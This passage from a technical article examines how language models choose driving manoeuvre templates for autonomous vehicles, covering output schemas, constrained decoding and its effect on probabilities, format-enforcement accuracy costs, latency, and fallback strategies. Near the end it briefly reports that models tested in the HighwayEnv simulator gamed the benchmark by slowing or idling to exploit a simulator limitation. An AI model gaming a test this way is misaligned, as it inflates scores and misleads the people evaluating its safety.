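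Removing options can also leave the car stuck. If the map is out of date, the software may delete the only way round an obstacle, and a car that can never cross a solid line may wait indefinitely behind a broken-down lorry. It seems safest to remove options that use lanes that don't physically exist, and to allow some exceptions to rules that human drivers occasionally have to break.

### From a word to a movement

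The same template can lead to quite different driving, depending on the software that carries it out. Baimbetova and colleagues use a fixed parser to turn the model's text into a number from 0 to 4, which sets a target speed and heading. The acceleration is (target speed − current speed) / Δ*t*, capped at what the car can physically do. The templates don't include "stop", so the car stops for a pedestrian only if the target speed is low enough or the model answers "decelerate" several times in a row. Without examples in its prompt, their largest model avoided a collision in 34 of 50 runs. They don't say whether a "stop" template would have helped in the other 16.

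The truck study puts more of the work into the controller. It uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following another vehicle:

*dv*/*dt* = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*g*/*s*)²]

*g* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

The language model chooses the cruise speed *v*₀ and the time gap *T*. The other quantities are the truck's speed *v*, the actual gap *s*, the desired gap *g*, the minimum gap at standstill *s*₀, the closing speed Δ*v*, and comfortable limits for acceleration (*a*) and braking (*b*). The exponent is usually 4.

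In one of Zhao and Wang's examples, the truck is travelling at 25 metres a second with its time gap set to 2 seconds, and a slower car is 20 metres ahead. The desired gap is at least 50 metres, so (*g*/*s*)² is at least 6.25, and the formula gives braking of more than five times *a* at any cruise speed the model selects. But the formula only accounts for the vehicle ahead. Before its driving training, a 14-billion-parameter model also selected a lane change to the right, where another car was 5.7 metres behind, and after training it kept the truck in its lane.

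Zhao and Wang attribute much of the improvement after training to the controller. Their description suggests that the controller was the same in both sets of runs. If so, it can explain why most of the models did well overall, but not why they improved.

*LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023), an older approach, turns the language model's choice into terms in a controller's cost function. The model picks a range for acceleration and steering, because Sha and colleagues thought such models handle exact numbers poorly, and the software takes the midpoint of the range as a target. The model also picks weights from a fixed pool. The controller adds a penalty for missing the target to the costs it already has for following the planned path, driving smoothly and keeping a safe distance.

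To see what this does, suppose the model picks a range of −3 to −1 metres per second squared, so the target is −2. If the other costs add up to *a*², which favours a steady speed, and the penalty has weight *w*, the controller minimises

*a*² + *w*(*a* + 2)²

and the result is *a* = −2*w* / (1 + *w*). With *w* = 1, the car brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and with *w* = 4 at 1.6. The model's decision is therefore a strong suggestion. The controller can soften a bad choice, which Sha and colleagues consider useful because an answer took about 2.5 seconds on average. It can soften a good choice in the same way.

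In 25 scenes at junctions without traffic lights, the controller alone had two collisions and four late arrivals. When the language model set the targets and weights, there were no collisions and two late arrivals. When the model also chose which vehicles to consider, late arrivals fell to one, but the average trip took 42.2 seconds instead of 30.7. At roundabouts, the combined cost barely changed (110.3 against 112.7).

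LAP's answers change the lower layers more. The speed choice raises or lowers the reference speed by a fixed amount, or leaves it unchanged, and the mode choice switches planners. The fast mode treats other vehicles as points and searches a set of sampled paths, while the shape-aware mode uses each vehicle's full outline. The model answers once a second, or when an obstacle appears, while the control loop runs up to 100 times a second.

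Li and colleagues tested each mode in 20 overtaking runs at each traffic density. With one other vehicle, both succeeded every time. With two, the fast mode's success rate fell to 75%. With five, it fell to 5%, compared with 95% for the shape-aware mode. On a full lap with ten other vehicles, LAP's best time in ten attempts was 269 seconds, with one collision. A planner that always used full outlines took 526 seconds and had no collisions.

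The choice of mode clearly matters, but these results don't show that a language model is needed to make it. A rule that switches to the shape-aware mode whenever two or more vehicles are close would fit the overtaking results just as well. Li and colleagues argue that fixed rules generalise poorly, but they don't test such a rule in their own system.

### How much detail a template should carry

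More detail helps if the model gets it right. Peng and colleagues measured how far the best of six predicted paths was from the one a human driver took. The average error was 0.84 metres when their model used its own timeline of templates and 0.48 metres when they supplied the correct one. They conclude that most of the error comes from choosing the wrong templates, but by these figures the correct timeline removed only about 43% of it.

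But detailed templates are harder to predict. Zheng and colleagues divided five seconds of driving into shorter and shorter steps, with one of four speed labels for each step, and counted the patterns that occurred in their training data:

| Length of each step | Possible patterns | Patterns observed | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 4 | 4 | 1.761 |
| 2.5 s | 16 | 14 | 2.871 |
| 1.25 s | 256 | 122 | 4.453 |
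| 1 s | 1,024 | 221 | 5.100 |

Entropy measures how hard the pattern is to guess. Measured in bits, an entropy of 1.761 corresponds to about 3.4 equally likely options, and 5.100 to about 34. Shorter steps gave better trajectories when the model was given the correct labels, but brought no benefit when it had to predict them itself, so Zheng and colleagues used one label for the whole five seconds. A longer list of options may also make the model's choice depend more on their order.

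Counting correct labels can make a detailed set of templates look worse than it is. In Wang and colleagues' test, Apollo matched both the annotated path and the annotated speed in only 18.5% of cases, against 75.2% for DriveMLM, yet its driving score was less than five points lower. The difference between "keep" and "decelerate", for instance, may hardly matter if the planner slows down for the car ahead under either label.

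### A short label or written reasoning

Many systems ask the model to reason in writing before it decides. In another version of *DriveMA*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this with naming a single template by training models of three sizes to output free-form reasoning, structured reasoning, one template or nothing before the trajectory. The table gives the distance in metres between the predicted and recorded positions after five seconds, on unusual scenes from Waymo's driving data.

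| Model size (parameters) | Nothing | Free-form reasoning | Structured reasoning | One template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4.02 | 3.93 | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| 4 billion | 3.64 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 3.49 |
| 9 billion | 3.62 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.49 |

The single template gave the smallest error at every size and took less time to produce. The written reasoning also ended in a decision based on the same template labels, so the comparison mostly shows how much error and time are added by making the model write an argument first.

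The template's lead over structured reasoning shrinks as the models grow, from 26 centimetres for the smallest model to 5 for the middle one and 1 for the largest. The 1-centimetre lead is too small to mean much without error margins. When Zheng and colleagues supplied the correct text, reasoning beat the template in the two larger models, by up to 9 centimetres. The result is good evidence about small models that have to run in a car, but little evidence about a model the size of DeepSeek V3.2.

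Peng and colleagues, who used a much larger dataset, found that reasoning helped. A version of their model that always wrote reasoning along with its templates had an error of 0.80 metres, compared with 0.84 for templates alone. Their final model reduced the error to 0.77 metres by reasoning in only about 15% of scenes. Forcing it to reason in every scene raised the error to 0.93 metres, perhaps partly because they had trained it to reason mainly about scenes that were difficult for it.

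Templates alone contribute only a small part of DriveMA's performance. Adding them raised the 2-billion-parameter model's score on Waymo's metric, which is based on human raters' preferences, from 7.741 to 7.804. Zheng and colleagues call these "useful but limited gains". Further training on driving decisions, with rewards for choosing the right template and following it, raised the score to 8.060. On the hardest scenes, adding templates without that training lowered the score from 7.094 to 6.832.

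## Enforcing the output schema

A language model can pick a sensible manoeuvre and still return an answer that the driving software cannot use. It may write "slow down" when the list contains "speed down", or put a friendly sentence in front of the JSON. An output schema is a formal description of the answers that the software accepts. For the seven templates of Reason–Imagine–Act, a small one could look like this:

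```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "rationale": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 200},
    "decision": {"enum": ["stop", "speed up", "speed down",
      "maintain speed", "lane changing left",
      "lane changing right", "normal behavior"]}
  },
  "required": ["rationale", "decision"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A valid answer has these two fields and no others. The rationale is free text of up to 200 characters, and the decision must match one of the seven names exactly.

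### Asking, checking and blocking

The easiest way to get an answer that follows the schema is to ask for it in the prompt. Sun and colleagues do this with what they call a strict schema, but a prompt doesn't force the model to follow it. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting the data from a receipt. One model followed the schema every time, and the other four broke it in one to three tasks each.

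The software can also check each answer against the schema and ask the model again if the answer fails. This takes too long on a road. In the lorry example, two answers of 4.13 seconds each would take 8.3 seconds, and the car would hit the lorry about a second before the second one finished if nothing else slowed it. A retry may also repeat the mistake. Chavan sampled answers at three temperatures and found that the failures persisted, so a retry probably needs to tell the model what was wrong.

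Constrained decoding prevents the invalid answer from appearing at all. Before the software picks each token, it works out which tokens could continue a valid answer, sets the probability of all the others to zero (this is called masking), and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

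*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / *Z* if token *v* is in the permitted set *A*, and 0 otherwise

*Z* = Σ *p*(*u*), summed over all tokens *u* in *A*

Here *p* is the model's own probability for the next token and *q* is the probability after masking. The set *A* changes with every token. Right after the opening quotation mark of the decision, it contains only tokens that can start one of the seven names.

The computing time added by enforcing a schema depends on the software. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed most models by less than 4%. Outlines, an older tool, took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average to prepare a schema, and 19.5 seconds for the worst one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports that masking slowed a server by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, although Verma had expected it to at least halve the server's output.

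A car could prepare its schemas before setting off, even if the software removes options to suit the road, such as "lane changing right" in the rightmost lane. Seven templates form only 127 possible shortlists, so the car could store a schema for each.

### What happens to the synonyms

Suppose the model has reached the decision field and splits its probability among four answers, only two of which the schema allows. For simplicity, assume each answer is one token.

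| Answer | On the list? | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| lane changing left | yes | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| overtake | no | 0.25 | 0 |
| slow down | no | 0.20 | 0 |
| speed down | yes | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The probabilities of the permitted answers add up to *Z* = 0.55, so "lane changing left" gets 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73 and "speed down" gets 0.15 / 0.55 = 0.27.

"Slow down" and "speed down" mean the same thing, so the model had put a total of 0.35 on slowing. But masking compares only strings, so the 0.20 on "slow down" is lost instead of being added to "speed down". Rescaling then favours whichever permitted answer was already ahead.

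Masking can reverse the decision. If the model gives a probability of 0.45 to "slow down", 0.25 to "speed down" and 0.30 to "lane changing left", the two options for slowing total 0.70. Masking removes "slow down" because it isn't in the schema. The car then changes lanes 55% of the time if the software samples from the remaining options, or every time if it always takes the top-scoring token.

A designer can reduce this problem by choosing names that people commonly use. "Speed down" is unusual English, and a model trained on human writing will often write "slow down" instead. The schema could also accept both and map them to the same template.

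The wording of the permitted labels can affect a model's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on film reviews rather than traffic. They asked four small models to label reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked those two words and permitted only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points.

Names that share a first word cause a different problem. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that masking removes tokens that immediately break the format, without considering where the remaining tokens lead. Suppose the model gives 0.50 to "lane keeping", 0.40 to "speed down" and 0.10 to "lane changing left", but "lane keeping" isn't on the list. Masking still allows "lane", with its full probability of 0.60, because "lane changing left" starts with it. Once the software has picked "lane", masking blocks "keeping" and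 leaves only "changing". The car now changes lanes with a probability of 0.60, although the model gave that manoeuvre only 0.10.

Masking whole names instead would give "lane changing left" a probability of 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20 and "speed down" 0.80. Lee and colleagues note that sampling exactly from such a distribution is intractable in general. It is easy with seven short names, because the software can compute each one's probability. Using names that start with different words would also avoid the problem.

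### The fallback that no longer happens

In the four-answer example, 45% of the answers generated without masking are not on the list. The software would reject them and use its fallback, which might be to slow gently in the current lane. Masking prevents these invalid answers, so the software never needs the fallback.

Suppose a motorcycle is in the left lane, so "speed down" is right and "lane changing left" is wrong. Masking raises the probability of "speed down" from 0.15 to 0.27, but it also raises the probability of "lane changing left" from 0.40 to 0.73.

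Whether masking is an improvement depends on how harmful the fallback is. Let the harm from a wrong lane change be 1, the harm from the right answer 0, and the harm from the fallback *f*. The expected harm is 0.40 + 0.45*f* without masking and 0.73 with it. Masking is therefore better only if *f* is above 0.73, meaning the fallback is nearly three quarters as harmful as steering into a motorcycle, and a gentle slowdown is usually less harmful than that.

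The software could keep the warning by recording *Z*. A value of 0.55 means that the model put 45% of its probability on answers outside the list. A system could use its fallback whenever *Z* is too low. Recording *Z* requires access to the model's probabilities, which a remote service may not provide.

### Why the right answer can't become less likely

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking never lowers the chance of the right answer, provided that the schema permits that answer and that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same.

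The proof is short. Let the right answer consist of the tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. Without masking, its probability *P* is the product of the probabilities of those tokens, each given the ones before it. With masking, each factor is divided by the *Z* for that step, so

*P*(masked) = *P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ)

Every *Z* is a sum of probabilities and can't exceed 1. Dividing by the *Z* values therefore can't lower *P*, and it raises *P* if masking removes a competing token at any step.

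The theorem applies only to the probability of the right answer. In the "lane keeping" example, the probability of "speed down" stays at 0.40, as the theorem requires, but the unwanted lane change becomes six times as likely.

An incomplete template list breaks the second condition. In the ambulance example, masking sets the probability of "pull onto the shoulder" to zero, so the model has to return something else, such as "stop". Without masking, the software still couldn't have carried out "pull onto the shoulder", but the unlisted answer would have revealed the gap in the list.

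A schema can also accidentally exclude the right answer. Models often wrap JSON in a code fence, a pair of markers used to display text as code on a web page. If the schema requires the answer to start with a brace, masking blocks the fence even when it is the model's most likely opening. Nguyen and colleagues say that designers who accept fenced answers must write the schema to permit them.

In the paper's own tests, answers wrapped in code fences count as failures, which makes the results without masking look worse. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on school maths problems when prompted for JSON without masking, and 86.7% with masking. A more forgiving parser would probably have recovered part of that difference without making the model's answers worse.

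### Losses measured on other tasks

Several experiments found that enforcing a format makes answers worse, which seems to contradict the theorem. Their tasks included maths, logic puzzles and calendar entries, but none involved driving.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 problems each. When asked for JSON, the models gave valid answers 61.5% of the time and correct answers 19.7% of the time. When Ray enforced a schema that allowed only the answer, validity rose to 100% and accuracy fell to 11.0%. The share of answers that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

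When the models were simply asked for JSON, some of their correct answers were unusable because of their format. If only usable answers count, asking for JSON and enforcing the schema are almost equally accurate, at 12.0% and 11.0%. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate with enforcement because it had handled the plain request so badly.

In Ray's calendar test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement cut the share of correct ones from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

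Masking alone can't easily explain this. If the unmasked answers were already valid, masking had almost nothing to remove, so every *Z* should have been close to 1 and the answers should have barely changed. The check and the decoder may have applied different rules. A validator accepts JSON fields in any order and with any spacing, while a constrained decoder may allow only one order and one spacing. Ray found that another model's accuracy depended on which decoding software ran it, but didn't isolate the cause of the calendar errors.

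An error like this would matter for the truck in the previous section, whose language model sets a cruise speed and a time gap. A schema could limit both to a sensible range, but it would accept any wrong number inside that range.

Verma compared free text, a request for JSON and enforced JSON on 200 school maths problems, with five runs for each condition:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
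|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The request lowered scores only slightly or even raised them, while enforcement lowered them by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. Verma concludes that the decoder causes the loss and that the size of the loss depends on the model.

Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Across six models with openly available weights, three reasoning tasks and four formats, just asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations with a statistically significant effect, the effect was already present when the prompt only asked for the format.

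### Prompts, reasoning and model size

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama3-8B, a close relative of Verma's third model, on problems from the same maths collection that Verma used. Enforcement raised its score from 42.1% to 71.8%, a gain of about 30 points, whereas Verma found a loss of 25.

The starting points explain a large part of this. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, only 58.7% of Llama's JSON answers were readable without masking, and the rest were counted as wrong. Verma's Llama scored 80.5% when only asked for JSON, so either it formatted its answers better or the scoring was more lenient. Enforcement can therefore repair many more broken answers in Nguyen and colleagues' test than in Verma's, where there are few to repair.

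A schema can also affect the answer by shortening or removing the reasoning before it, which the theorem assumes is fixed. A small model that needs to write out an intermediate sum can't do so if the schema has room only for the result.

Ray tested four models on 20 examples of each type of task. Accuracy was 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 31.5% with a plain request for JSON, 36.5% with a schema that included a rationale field, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards. The study is small, but Nguyen and colleagues found a similar advantage for reasoning before formatting. Llama3-8B reached 77.8% when it reasoned freely and then gave a masked answer, compared with 71.8% when it both reasoned and answered inside the JSON. The change added fewer than 15 tokens. Lee and colleagues, who disagree with Verma about the cause of the accuracy loss, also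 recovered most of it by separating reasoning from formatting.

Stronger models usually lose less accuracy. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss in the commercial models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. But *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that the larger Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on problems from a hard mathematics competition, and argues that other tests were too easy to reveal the effect. This suggests that the loss depends on how much capacity the model has left after the task itself.

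In driving, a large remote model choosing among seven templates on a quiet motorway would then lose little, while a small model running inside the car could lose more, especially in a complicated scene. This is a guess based on other tasks. A driving team could easily test it by running the same scenes through the same model with and without masking.

### The order of the fields

Because each token depends only on the text before it, a rationale written after the decision can't influence it. In symbols, with *x* for the prompt, *d* for the decision and *r* for the rationale, the model produces

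*P*(*d*, *r* | *x*) = *P*(*d* | *x*) × *P*(*r* | *x*, *d*)

when the decision comes first, and

*P*(*d*, *r* | *x*) = *P*(*r* | *x*) × *P*(*d* | *x*, *r*)

when the rationale comes first. In the first case, the decision depends on the prompt alone, and deleting the rationale afterwards would change nothing about how the car drives. In the second, what the model writes about the traffic can change its choice.

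Sun and colleagues list the decision before the rationale. If DeepSeek V3.2 writes them in that order, the rationale explains a choice the model has already made. Some models write out reasoning before the visible answer, and this reasoning can still affect the decision.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gives field order as one reason for the 10 to 30% losses that Tam and colleagues reported under strict formats in 2024. JSON can force a model to fill in the answer before it has finished reasoning. The small schema at the start of this section therefore puts the rationale first.

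Putting the decision first does have the advantage of speed in a car, because the software can act on the template while the model is still writing its explanation. If the explanation comes first, the car has to wait for it, and a long one may use up the token limit before the model reaches the decision. In one of Verma's tests on maths problems, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of the answers and accuracy was 51.6%. With 512 tokens, 3.0% were cut off and accuracy was 92.0%.

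Masking doesn't prevent this, because a JSON object that is cut off partway is still invalid. In Nguyen and colleagues' maths test, only 88.4% of one small model's JSON answers were readable even with masking, perhaps because the model ran out of tokens on the rest. The example schema limits the rationale to 200 characters, which leaves enough tokens for the decision that follows. The DriveMA comparison suggests that it may be better to leave out the rationale for very small models.

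### Valid answers with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested whether output that follows a schema also contains the correct values. It asked 21 models to extract information into JSON from encyclopedia passages, scanned documents and meeting recordings, all supplied as text so that a model's ability to process images or audio wouldn't affect the results. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.3% of cases and filled in 79.8% of the values correctly, but only 46.9% of its answers were correct in every field.

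The best model on each type of source got 83.0% of the values right for the passages, 67.2% for the scanned documents and 23.7% for the meetings. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong if the expected value was "American", as did correct items in the wrong order. The meeting transcripts were also much longer than a typical driving prompt, so the 23.7% is weak evidence of how often a model would misread a short scene description.

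In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when models extracted data from PDF files. For one type of document, 90% of the answers were valid but only 12.5% passed the content check.

In Chavan's tests, masking corrected outputs that broke the schema but not bad outputs that satisfied it. Two models wrote the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and masking raised their score on that task from 0 to 100%. Another task required two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model returned only the search, and masking didn't help because the schema accepted a single action. A third model included the email, but the message read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", which passed every check. A driving model could likewise fill its rationale field with meaningless text.

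Of these tasks, Verma's function-calling test is probably the closest to picking a template. The model selects a software function from a list and fills in its arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid calls every time without enforcement. Enforcing the schema changed nothing for them, and only about 55% of their calls were correct. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and the share of correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%.

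Verma also included requests that none of the functions could handle. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of these cases, but Mistral-7B did so in only 46.0%. In a driving schema, the equivalent of making no call would be a "none of these" option, though some models might rarely choose it.

### A published driving schema

A much larger schema comes from NeoAD, a driving system that Xia Wang and colleagues presented in *Drive Like Humans, Plan Like Machines*, a workshop paper in CVF's *Autonomous Understanding Through Open-world Perception and Integrated Language models for On-road Tasks* (2026). A vision-language model describes a single front-camera image in JSON for the motion planner. The description's five parts are, in order, the scene, the infrastructure, the objects that need attention, the risks and the recommendations.

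Almost every value comes from a closed list. A traffic light can be "red", "yellow", "green", "off" or "unknown". The seven recommendations include "slow_down", "keep_lane" and "yield_to_ped", but none covers speeding up or changing lanes, so they work more like advice to the planner than templates. The prompt bans numbers and written reasoning, and instructs the model to answer "unknown" or leave a list empty when it is unsure.

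The parts are in a sensible order, because the model describes the objects and risks before it recommends anything. The prompt specifies valid JSON, but the model doesn't always provide a usable list of objects. When the list is missing or unusable, the planner has to rely on its sensor data alone.

Constrained decoding could enforce the field names and the closed lists, but some rules would need a separate check. For example, each risk must refer to objects that appear elsewhere in the same answer, which a standard JSON schema can't express.

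Turning the prompt into a formal schema would also expose some mistakes in it, because software that compiles a schema needs exact definitions, whereas a model may infer what the prompt means. One rule requires the objects named in a risk to exist in a field called "objects", but the field is named "attention_objects". Two other fields have no list of permitted values.

A schema cannot check whether the description matches the road. If the light is red and the model writes "green", the answer still satisfies the schema, and the planner needs another source, such as a separate traffic-light detector, to find the error.

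## Handling answers that are late, invalid or unsafe

A schema can't ensure that an answer arrives on time or that a valid answer is safe. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres while it waits two seconds for a template, so the answer describes what to do in a scene that has since changed. Much of that scene moves along with the car, and in the lorry example the gap would shrink by only about 17 metres in two seconds. But another car may have entered the left lane after the software described it as free and before the model answers "lane changing left".

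### Measured response times

In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) timed nine vision-language models as they chose a delivery robot's path from a camera image. Their median times ranged from 1.7 to 22 seconds, and the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a median of 8.1 seconds. *AutoMoT* (2026) lists times for vision-language-action models built for driving. The table includes some of the times from each paper.

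| Model | Time per answer | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 22.0 s | 660 m |
| AutoVLA, slow mode | 10.5 s | 316 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1 s | 243 m |
| OpenEMMA | 7.7 s | 230 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 s | 51 m |
| AutoVLA, fast mode | 1.1 s | 32 m |
| SimLingo | 0.43 s | 13 m |
| AutoMoT | 0.12 s | 4 m |

Reported response times depend heavily on who measured them. *MindDrive* (2025) gives about 1.1 seconds for a driving model called ORION and 0.54 for its own model. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) ran both on a consumer graphics card and measured 0.25 seconds for each. A median also doesn't show how long the slowest answers take. When Peng and colleagues queried Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from their robot over a mobile network, the median rose to 2.7 seconds and the slowest answer took 4.5.

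Running the model in the vehicle removes the need for a network connection but means using a weaker computer. On the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles, *Trailblazer-F* (2026) cut one driving model's latency from 1.7 to 0.87 seconds and another's from 5.1 to 3.7, though neither model picks templates. *ParkSense* (2026) estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model on the same hardware would take 6 to 12 seconds to read an image and write 150 tokens. This estimate is slightly low, because the paper's own inputs add up to 8 to 14 seconds.

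A smaller model can take longer to respond. Benfenati, Azimi and colleagues (2026), in *Before Parc Fermé*, removed 20% of a 3-billion-parameter model that sets controller parameters for a one-tenth-scale car. The smaller model generated about 51 tokens a second, up from 45, but its response time doubled from 4.1 to 8.2 seconds because it wrote longer answers. A template name needs only a few tokens, which take about a tenth of a second at that speed once the model has read the prompt. For a decision layer, shortening the answer probably saves more time than shrinking the model.

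### Driving on while the model thinks

The usual remedy for delay is the fast planner introduced earlier. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) describes a cruder method used in earlier systems, which ran the model on every other simulation step and repeated the previous command in between. The paper's own design gives a small, fast network the current camera frame and the large model's older interpretation of the scene. Training randomly varies the age of that interpretation so that the fast network learns to work with outdated information. Each step takes 32 milliseconds.

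Old guidance can also do harm. In the straight-road example from the first section, the slow model's advice made the driving worse between frames 25 and 40. No fixed query interval suited all 14 types of difficult scene tested. The best interval ranged from every frame to every 50th, and one type went best without the slow model. *ASSCG* adds a small network that decides at every frame whether to query the slow model, reuse its last advice or ignore that advice. The network raised the overall driving score by 2.28 points, to 67.28, and cut average response time by about 60%.

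A simpler protection is to give every decision an expiry time. *Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) also gives each decision conditions that must stay true (such as a gap of at least 12 metres ahead), conditions that cancel it (such as a time to collision below 2 seconds) and a fallback action. Ordinary software checks the conditions at every step without waiting for the model.

In their motorway simulation, the "effective lag" fell from 3.07 seconds to −0.01 when they raised the permitted lifetime of a decision from one second to four. All five lags they report are close to four seconds minus the permitted lifetime, so a lag of zero means that one answer lasts until the next is ready. The model was no faster, and its answers were still based on equally old views of the scene. None of the ten runs at each setting had a collision, but with only ten runs, the 95% interval for the collision-free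 rate is 72% to 100%. Longer lifetimes also slowed the car, from 73 km/h to 50 km/h with a lifetime of 12 seconds.

### A slow model advising a fast planner

Peng and colleagues combined several of these remedies on a real four-wheeled robot that drives on campus pavements at up to 0.5 metres a second. Five times a second, its planner proposes and scores 64 four-second paths. The software numbers the 18 best and draws them on the camera image, and the vision-language model returns one number or "stop".

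The model helps choose among the planner's paths because the planner often ranks them badly. In about 2,000 difficult scenes, the planner's top-ranked path was on average 1.64 metres from the path a human operator took, compared with 1.16 metres for Gemini 3 Flash's choice and 0.39 metres for the best path available. In routine scenes the model chose worse than the planner, so the robot shouldn't follow the model's choice automatically.

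By the time an answer arrives, the robot has moved and the planner has new paths. The software shifts the chosen path to the robot's present position, drops the part already driven and measures how close each new path comes to the rest. It turns those distances into probabilities and mixes them with the planner's:

*p* = (1 − α) *p*(planner) + α *p*(model)

α = λ / (λ + 1) × exp(−*t* / τ)

Here *t* is the age of the advice, and the robot used λ = 3 and τ = 5 seconds. Suppose the planner gives 0.7 to going straight and 0.3 to bearing left, while the model's choice translates into 0.1 and 0.9. When the advice is fresh, α is 0.75 and bearing left scores 0.75. After 2.7 seconds, α is 0.44 and bearing left still scores higher, at 0.56. The two options tie at about four seconds, after which going straight scores higher.

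The robot sends a new query every second without waiting for earlier answers, and uses the answer to the most recent query that has one. In a simple simulator, mixing in the model's advice this way kept the success rate at about 78% with delays of five seconds. A robot that followed the model's old path until the next answer arrived almost never succeeded once the delay reached four seconds. The simulated model's advice was late but always stayed correct, and giving it less weight as it aged made results slightly worse. Peng and colleagues still reduce the weight because real scenes can change, but they did not field-test the mix without this reduction.

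On five real routes, a human had to take over 3.49 times per 100 metres with the planner alone and 8.15 times when the robot followed the old path. Taking the new path closest to the model's choice, with no fading or mixing, reduced this to 1.74, and the full mix reduced it to 0.87. Most of the improvement over following the old path therefore came from taking the closest new path.

The test may have been short. Peng and colleagues give takeover rates instead of counts, but the five lowest rates are almost exactly in the ratio 2:3:4:5:8. That would fit two to eight takeovers per method, over about 230 metres each. If so, the planner alone needed eight takeovers and the mix needed two. Two equally good methods would split ten takeovers at least that unevenly about 11% of the time.

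### The robot's parser and safe default

The robot's parser doesn't require an exact format. It removes code fences, takes the first JSON object it finds, and accepts "select" for "select_trajectory" and "halt" for "stop". If the answer is just a number, the parser chooses the path with that number on the image. If there is no such path, it uses the number as a row in the table of paths, counting from zero.

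That last step is a guess. In one field image, the model wrote that paths 9, 18, 42 and 49 led towards a pedestrian and that path 30 was safe. Suppose the table lists these five paths in numerical order and the model answers "3", meaning the third row, path 30. The parser would take path 42. The model's description of this image suggests that not every choice is safe, although Peng and colleagues write that any choice is "safe by construction" because the planner has already checked the paths. In a car, it would be better to reject a number that matches no listed path.

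If the parser can't read an answer, the robot uses the planner's top-ranked option or stops. If the latest valid answer is more than five seconds old, the robot stops or drives using only the planner, with cautious stopping rules. In the run for which Peng and colleagues plot delays, every answer arrived in time, so that run didn't test the limit. This robot travels 2.5 metres in five seconds, while a car at 30 metres a second travels 150 metres. The robot also operates only where it can stop safely at any moment, which a car on a motorway can't do.

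### Four fallbacks and where each goes wrong

When the language model gives no usable answer, the car's software can repeat the last valid decision, keep the lane, brake, or hand over to a conventional planner. Repeating "maintain speed" on an empty road is harmless, but repeating "lane changing left" after the car has finished the change sends it another lane to the left, possibly into oncoming traffic.

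Keeping the lane avoids that, unless a planned maneuver has put the car in the wrong lane. A car halfway past a broken-down van on a two-way road needs to return to its own side, but a fallback that keeps the current lane would leave it in the path of oncoming traffic.

Whether braking is a safe fallback depends on the traffic behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres a second, 15 metres apart. If the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the rear car does the same one second later, they collide three seconds after the front car starts braking. Tests in HighwayEnv can miss this kind of risk. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) found that one model reached a 94% success rate there with very conservative driving, and that models often exploited a limitation of the simulator by slowing or idling. A braking fallback could look good there for the same reason.

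A conventional planner can at least react to all of this, but it may be the reason the car needed help. In a test scene in *LeAD* (2025), a disabled vehicle blocked the lane, there was oncoming traffic, and the conventional planner stopped the car. The language model then proposed a lane change. If its answer had been unreadable, handing control back to the planner would have left the car where it was.

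The right fallback depends on what the car is doing when the model fails, and the software should have it ready beforehand. Qiu and Schotten's decision format has a field for this fallback. Ordinary software could update that field at every step, setting it to "return to own lane" while overtaking and "slow gently" while following another vehicle.

### A planner as safety check

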